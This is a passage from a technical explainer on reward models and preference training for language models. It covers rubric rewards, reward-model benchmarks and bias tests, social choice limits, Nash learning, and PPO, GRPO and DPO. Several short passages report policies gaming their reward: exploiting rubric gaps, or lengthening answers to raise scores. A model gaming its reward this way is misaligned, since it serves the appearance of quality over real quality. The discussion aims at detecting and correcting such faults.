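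*Rubrics as Rewards*, one of several studies of this approach that Wolfe reviews, used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, based on reference answers. Training on these rubrics gave better results than training on a judge's score out of ten. The gain over a judge that had the reference answer was marginal in the main experiments, but larger in one that used the training data of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Generic rubrics and rubrics written without reference answers did poorly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

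Rubrics can also have gaps. The developers of Rubicon, another system that Wolfe describes, looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards and added a rubric to penalise the tricks they found. Training then ran for much longer without collapsing.

Some developers combine rubrics with preference data. In *OpenRubrics*, one model writes a rubric and a second uses it to compare two answers. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% on tests of reward models, compared with 61.7% for the best other model of similar size. Its advantage was greatest on prompts with explicit instructions and smaller on subjective prompts, where developers most need an alternative to verifiable rewards.

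An ordinary reward model is still a good choice when developers have good comparisons and must score millions of answers with little compute. Written critiques suit questions whose answers take reasoning to check, and rubrics suit tasks where experts can list what a good answer needs. The choice also depends on the judge, and most published comparisons use judges from 2025 or earlier.

### Accuracy on unseen answers

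The simplest test is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum at 60–75%. Label noise limits this accuracy. If 84% of labels are right, as the earlier calculation from agreement rates suggested, a reward model that always ranked answers correctly would match only 84% of them. Held-out pairs also share the biases of the training pairs, so learning the raters' biases raises a reward model's accuracy on this test.

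Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to avoid some of these problems. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25%. Most domains label answers by checking whether they are correct, for example with a program that tests whether an answer obeys an instruction, rather than by asking people which they prefer. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

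The table compares the top-ranked reward model, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge. Both date from 2025.

| Domain | What the test requires | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spot invented facts and other errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Check constraints such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
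| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Judge when to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Prefer an answer that addresses the actual question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Treat equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The last domain, ties, tests for a fault that pairwise accuracy misses. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise training might push the policy towards one colour.

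### Checks for length, formatting and opening words

An average can hide a consistent bias, so researchers also change one feature of an answer and hold the rest constant. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, including the Skywork model in the table. To test for length bias, they paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a wordier correct answer of about 480. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

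An answer's opening words had a large effect. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Developers can run similar checks on formatting and on phrases added before an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before the same answer and checks whether the score changes.

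A more natural test uses existing preference data. *BiasReducer* (2026) picks out pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, then keeps those where people preferred the shorter answer. People often like detail, so a reward model need not ignore length. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models were skewed towards length by 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for human choices. Training on examples that varied length, jargon and vagueness reduced the models' skew to 45.2%, but lowered performance on the original RewardBench by about 0.9%.

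Fein and colleagues tried a fix that needs no retraining. They averaged the model's internal states for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference as the hedging direction, and removed that component before computing the score. This reduced the penalty for hedging and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. A similar correction for length reduced accuracy to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users who were wrong also removed agreement with users who were right.

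Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model against the Skywork reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has gone or has moved elsewhere, so developers have to examine the answers a policy produces after optimisation. None of the 30 published bias corrections they reviewed reported enough of this evidence.

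### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Lambert and Calandra called the underlying difficulty objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the result by other tests, such as benchmarks or users' opinions. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The term comes from robotics and control, where the model that predicts a machine's movements most accurately is not always the best one for steering it. Lambert and Calandra supported their argument with examples rather than measurements. One was a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program.

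*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that how well benchmark scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from several benchmarks, a method known as best-of-n. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

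They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, and the benchmark was much less informative. It identified the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some reward models with high scores gave little or no improvement. These had started from a different base model than the policy or been trained on different prompts.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for why the two uses differ. Best-of-n needs only the ranking, so a reward model that ranks perfectly is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ among the answers the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy usually gives one of three answers to a prompt. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 may rank them perfectly, but training on those scores would change the policy very slowly.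 Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would change it much faster.

The relevant quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies the minimum time by ten. Because the variance depends on the policy's answers, the same reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues saw poor results with mismatched base models, though they did not test this explanation.

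Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong existing reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, and built a sixth that ranked answers perfectly but gave them closely spaced scores. All six used the same overall scale.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
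|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, closely spaced scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial sixth model, and six cases are too few for precise estimates. Accuracy still matters, because widely spread but wrong scores quickly train the policy towards the wrong behaviour. In a second experiment, training on the reward model with the highest variance raised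 that model's score most but did not produce the best policy. Errors also become more harmful with longer training, since the policy has more time to exploit them.

Later work has improved the prediction, but it is still unreliable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by how much they harm training, since some are harmless and a few even help. The weighted accuracy usually correlates with the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two other personalised benchmarks.

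A reward model's benchmark score does not always predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best chat results, but a higher score on RewardBench did not always mean a better policy. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

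Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that reward model. Developers can then sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, label some pairs, and measure the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any bias correction on at least two starting policies, with best-of-n sampling or a training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These trials take more work than running a benchmark, but they test the scores on the kind of answers the policy will produce.

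## When the people giving feedback disagree

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. Even careful raters will disagree when their values differ, and training has to combine their conflicting judgements into that one score. It does this by some rule, whether or not anyone chose the rule. Social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences into joint decisions, helps to identify the rule and its drawbacks.

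### What one score loses

Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C to the same prompt. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one. Raters who chose at random would produce the same scores on average, and the reward doesn't favour any of the three answers when the policy is trained on this prompt.

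Comparisons can also hide how much people care. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer A, which is worth 0.6 to them against 0.5 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 1 to them against 0 for A. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The average values, which economists call utilities, point the other way:

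A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36

B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

RLHF would push the policy towards an answer worth about half as much on average. (Averaging treats one person's 0.5 as equal to another's, which is itself an ethical assumption.)

The result changes if raters hesitate over close calls. Suppose each rater picks A with probability σ(k × the difference in utility), where k measures how decisive raters are. At k = 5, the 60% choose A only 62% of the time, while the 40% choose B 99% of the time. A then wins 38% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. A wins a majority only when k is above about 16. Raters' hesitation therefore gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but this information decreases as raters become more decisive.

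### Fitted scores as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the comparison pool. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

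Borda counting favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Its critics say this rewards blandness. It can also pass over an answer that would beat every other in a direct vote. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: two raters rank three answers A, B, C, and three raters rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two. But A beats B unanimously, which lifts A's average win rate to 70%, against 60% for C and 20% for B, so a fully optimised policy would always give A.

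The outcome depends on B, which nobody ranks first. Without B in the pool, C would win 60% to 40%. B might just be a clumsier paraphrase of A, and language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This can change which answer wins, even though it looks like data cleaning. It replaces Borda counting with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so C would come first.

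Raters can also gain by lying. If C's three supporters falsely rank A last, A's win rate falls to 40% and C wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes RLHF open to manipulation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses a learner designed to be approximately immune to such manipulation.

Borda counting does rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent between answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. These conditions may describe ordinary noise fairly well, but they fail when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income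 students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The Borda result assumes that the model can score each answer independently. Real reward models share parameters between answers, which can cause other errors. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference if doing so reduces the total loss by fitting other comparisons better.

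### Cycles that no score can represent

The example with three raters is a Condorcet cycle. Each rater is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can agree with the majority on all three pairs. Liu, Long and colleagues also proved that if there are no cycles and no ties, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair. The result covers every kind of reward model, including those that don't use the Bradley–Terry formula.

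To estimate how likely cycles are, Liu, Long and colleagues assume that each person can rank all the answers strictly. With three answers there are six possible rankings, and in a simulation about 6% of the ways to divide a population among them produced a cycle. More answers make a cycle more likely. For a fixed panel of at least three raters and n answers, they proved that the chance of at least one cycle is at least

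1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound holds if each rater draws a ranking at random with all rankings equally likely. It also holds under the Luce model, which gives each answer a weight. A rater fills each place in the ranking by drawing from the remaining answers, with chances proportional to their weights. The weights must stay within fixed limits as n grows.

The theorem gives only limited support for Liu, Long and colleagues' conclusion that RLHF cannot fully align a model with human preferences. One cycle among thousands of answers is enough to satisfy it, even if all the answers in the cycle are poor. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn rater also prefers an answer of weight a to one of weight b with probability a / (a + b), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population's preferences exactly, and the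 cycles arise from the chance make-up of a small panel.

It is less clear how often cycles occur in real comparisons of answers. In their Skywork-Reward-V2 work, Liu and colleagues say that cycles commonly come from near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, from subjective tasks, and from conflicts between groups of raters. They keep a Bradley–Terry model and correct or down-weight comparisons that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible for near-ties, but in a conflict between groups it removes evidence of the disagreement. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows that more flexible preference models can learn cycles, raising accuracy from 75% to 100%. But its cycles were created artificially by judging each pair of answers on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

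Intense minorities may be the more common problem, since they can lose out without any cycle.

### How much average utility RLHF can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as the ratio of the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. Distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, so a distortion of 1 means no loss. In the earlier example of slight and strong preferences, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9.

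Their analysis places utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with the same decisiveness k for everyone. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which answer has the highest average utility. With k = 5, let 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Comparisons between any two answers then split almost exactly evenly, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's slight one. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other.

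Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF described below, achieves this lower limit exactly. For RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound equal to the square of the limit.

| Decisiveness k | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 0.2 | Nash learning, the best possible | RLHF without a penalty, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
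| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large k, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k, twice the best possible, and DPO has the same distortion in this analysis. The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes from users with different needs. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about k times as useful on average as the top-ranked one.

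Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k when the policy must stay close to a reference model. In their example with k = 5, there are three answers. A large majority values A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 3% of people value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend mostly on how they do against C. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins 3.6% of the time and A only 3.2%, because the 3% strongly prefer B to C. B therefore scores higher than A, although A would win 71% of direct comparisons between them.

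This matters only when the policy cannot learn to write C. Suppose the reference model almost never writes C, and writes A and B about half the time each. A limit of 0.69 nats on the KL divergence then lets the policy move nearly all its probability to A or to B, but not to C. RLHF trains the policy to write B, which has an average utility of 0.03, rather than A, which has an average utility of 0.19.

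*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply that Oko, Ulichney and colleagues presented in 2026, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model writes. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply studies RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. Over a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly as k × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the reference model. If that ratio is at most 1,000, B is 6.9. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

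The reply substantially weakens the case against RLHF as a way to serve the average user, if developers collect comparisons on answers from the reference model. Public datasets with answers from many other models do not meet that condition. The reply also does not remove the loss from relying on comparisons, since even the best method can lose a factor that grows with k. Average utility does not measure who bears the loss, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines.

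Better data can overcome some of these limits. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, as long as both are linked to that rater. With only one comparison each, a population that is indifferent looks the same as one split between strong opposing views. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. Developers would have to keep raters' identifiers in the data, and then decide whether to maximise average satisfaction or give more weight to people who are badly served.

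### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, does not use a single score. Developers train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. They then train the policy against a rival policy, rewarding each for writing answers that the model predicts people would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no rival can win more than half of the comparisons on average. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. In the example with five raters, it always gives C.

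Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps the lowest possible distortion whatever the reference model, the limit on KL divergence or the choice of pairs. Liu, Long and colleagues present it as a way to preserve minority preferences. But without a penalty, Nash learning mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the policy always gives that answer. In the example of slight and strong preferences, Nash learning with decisive raters would choose A, as RLHF does.

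The method requires a pairwise preference model and training the policy against a changing opponent, usually its own current or earlier versions. Developers also no longer have a score to inspect for each answer. They still have to decide whether a slim majority should prevail over a minority with more at stake. When the policy chooses randomly among answers, they must also decide whether people who ask the same question should get different ones.

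### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, for example as a mean and a variance. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the purpose of the comparison, is affecting the judgements.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained models on the combined data without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed, and the conflict was still detectable in the predicted scores. The answer itself explained 89% of the variation in those scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both.

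Siththaranjan and colleagues then compared safe answers with harmful ones produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so in 13.4%. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. They tested only the reward models' choices, not how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

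This remedy needs no new labels, and in the experiment it reduced accuracy only slightly. But comparisons alone provably don't determine average utility, and the remedy doesn't change that. Judging an answer by its lowest scores also gives objectors something close to a veto. That may be right for instructions on making weapons, but it could suppress useful medical or political information that a few people strongly dislike, so someone has to decide which objections should carry that much weight.

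### Models for groups and individuals

Pluralistic alignment covers methods that try to represent several points of view instead of merging them into one. Developers can train a reward model for each group of raters, or a set of reward models whose combined choices match the division of opinion in the population. The system can then show users several answers, let them choose a point of view, or draft a statement that different groups might accept. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains a single policy to maximize the reward of the group it serves worst.

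Adapting answers to the user can avoid some conflicts. In the example of slight and strong preferences, giving everyone their favourite answer yields an average utility of 0.76, only slightly better than the 0.70 from giving everyone B. Most of the loss therefore came from ignoring the strength of preferences, not from giving everyone the same answer.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for groups that overlap in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A user may belong to several groups but can receive only one answer, and training separately for every combination of ten groups could mean 1,024 training problems. Their method learns a single policy that uses each user's group memberships. It guarantees each group the same distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm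 of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is a much simpler case than open-ended conversation, and the test did not involve training a language model. The method also requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and in use. The groups help only if their members want similar things, so a developer who groups people by age and country may miss the division that matters, such as income in the Pell Grant example.

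Personalised reward models score responses according to each user's preferences. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a model of their own, so developers train a shared model and adjust it for each user with a small set of numbers estimated from that user's choices. This requires personal data, and Halpern and colleagues note that it could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Developers or regulators still have to limit personalisation, especially where giving one user what they want would harm someone else.

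### Rules that the public debates

Developers can also ask people to agree on principles, then train the model to follow them, as in constitutional AI. For example, a principle that the chatbot should mention financial aid a student may qualify for would protect poorer students, even if most customers skip that part of the answer. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used public input to write the principles. AI systems can also help groups deliberate, as the Habermas machine does by mediating between people to help them find common ground.

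Public deliberation takes time, and organisers have to recruit people who represent those affected. It also brings back the problem of combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by aggregating people's views about principles, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict. The organisers have to decide who takes part, how to settle disputes between participants and who interprets the result. However, the people affected can read and challenge written principles, unlike the weights in a reward model.

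## Training the language model on the preferences

Developers can use preference pairs or a reward model to change how likely the policy is to produce each answer. The main methods start from the same objective but try to solve it in different ways.

### The objective and its exact solution

For one prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability of giving it, and r(y) its reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value of

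average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)). Both this average and the average reward are taken over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model.

The two averages combine into one, the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)). Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), this is the same as

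−β × average of ln[ π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The products π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) are not probabilities, because their sum over all answers, Z, is usually not 1. Dividing them by Z gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's reference probability times e^(r/β), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

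Suppose the reference model gives one of three answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best probability at β = 1 | Best probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, C's reward multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20, but C was so rare under the reference model that its probability rises to only 12%. Halving β squares the multiplier to about 403, and C becomes the most common answer. The average reward rises from 0.32 under the reference model to 0.82 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.30 nats at β = 1 and 2.21 at β = 0.5. A policy that always gave C would earn a reward of 3, but at β = 1 its KL penalty would be larger, at ln 100, or about 4.6.

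The same formula appears in the economics of choice, where, as Zeng and colleagues explain, it describes someone who wants a high reward but is reluctant to depart from a default. Here the default is the reference model. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero however high its reward, because the formula only multiplies the probability that the reference model gave it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can differ from its probability under the reference model by more than a factor of e^(1/β).

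Developers cannot use the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible answers of 100 tokens.

### How PPO approaches the solution

PPO avoids the sum by working only with answers that the policy writes. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, sets out the training loop, which comes down to six steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, commonly 256 to 1,024, and the program stores the probability of each token.
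2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program credits this score to the last token and charges every token β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's. Over a whole answer, these charges add up to the penalty in the objective.
3. A value network, usually another language model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing these estimates with what followed gives each token an advantage, a measure of how much better it turned out than expected. If the expected reward is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token's advantage is about 0.3.
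4. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.
5. PPO repeats the update a few times on the same answers, but stops rewarding any change in a token's probability beyond a set ratio, often 20%. If a good token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, there is no further incentive to raise it above 0.12. This rule is called clipping.
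6. The updated policy writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

In the example, the average reward starts at 0.32, so C has a large advantage of 2.68. But the policy produces C only once in 100 tries, so early training mostly shifts probability from A to B. As an answer becomes more probable, its penalty grows. At the exact solution, reward minus penalty is the same for every answer (0.52 at β = 1), so no answer has an advantage and the policy stops changing on average.

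Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for β. At 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another's by e^10, or about 22,000, so the exact solution may nearly always give the top-scoring answer. PPO approaches that solution gradually, so the length of the run also limits how far the policy drifts. Lambert notes that many developers now drop the penalty entirely in RLVR.

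### How GRPO drops the value network

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates advantages without a value network. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards.

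When every token in an answer gets the same advantage, training on a good answer also reinforces any bad sentence in it. PPO's value network can in principle give the bad sentence a lower advantage, but the network takes up memory, and poor early estimates can make training erratic.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. This should reduce the slow learning that Razin and colleagues traced to closely spaced scores, but it can also magnify differences that are only noise. The division also changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt, so GRPO does not aim at exactly the solution above. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and omits the division.

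### What best-of-n does instead

Best-of-n samples n answers from the policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. In the example, the chance of returning C is the chance that it appears at least once, 1 − 0.99^n. This is 15% for 16 answers and 63% for 100.

Best-of-n is simple and reversible, but generating each reply takes n times as much computation. Rejection sampling, used for Llama 2 and Llama 3, moves this extra computation into training. Manning's *Rejection Sampling* calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference training, with no standard implementation. Best-of-n has also been highly competitive with reinforcement learning. Interconnects noted in 2023 that it gave better results in WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web.

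A better reward model may help best-of-n more than it helps PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same data. The larger one increased best-of-n's gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised the average score after PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of PPO's improvement was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

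### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the exact solution in reverse. If rewards determine the best policy, then a policy determines the rewards for which it would be best. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is still impossible to calculate, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so the term β ln Z cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d:

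−ln σ( β ln(π(c) / π₀(c)) − β ln(π(d) / π₀(d)) )

The example confirms the result. At β = 1, B's probability rises to 1.609 times its former value and A's falls to 0.592 times. The logarithms of these two factors differ by 0.476 + 0.524 = 1, which is the difference between the rewards.

The implicit reward of an answer y is β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)). Training raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight equal to β times the probability, computed from the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred. This probability starts at one half, because the policy and reference model agree and both implicit rewards are zero, and it shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. They also proved that, under mild conditions, implicit rewards can represent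 any reward function, up to differences that don't affect Bradley–Terry preference probabilities. Supporters of the universality claim can cite this result.

DPO also needs no new answers from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to six billion parameters and found that it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

### Cost, stability and results on the same data

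Lambert estimates that a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. The table applies this figure to each method, assuming all the models are the same size. It leaves out gradients and other working memory.

| Method | Models in memory | Memory for weights | Answers the policy must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | 56 GB | At least one per prompt, throughout training |
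| GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | 42 GB | A group per prompt, throughout training |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | 42 GB | At least two per prompt, throughout training |
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference model | 28 GB | None during training |
| Best-of-n | Policy, reward model | 28 GB | n for every reply to a user |

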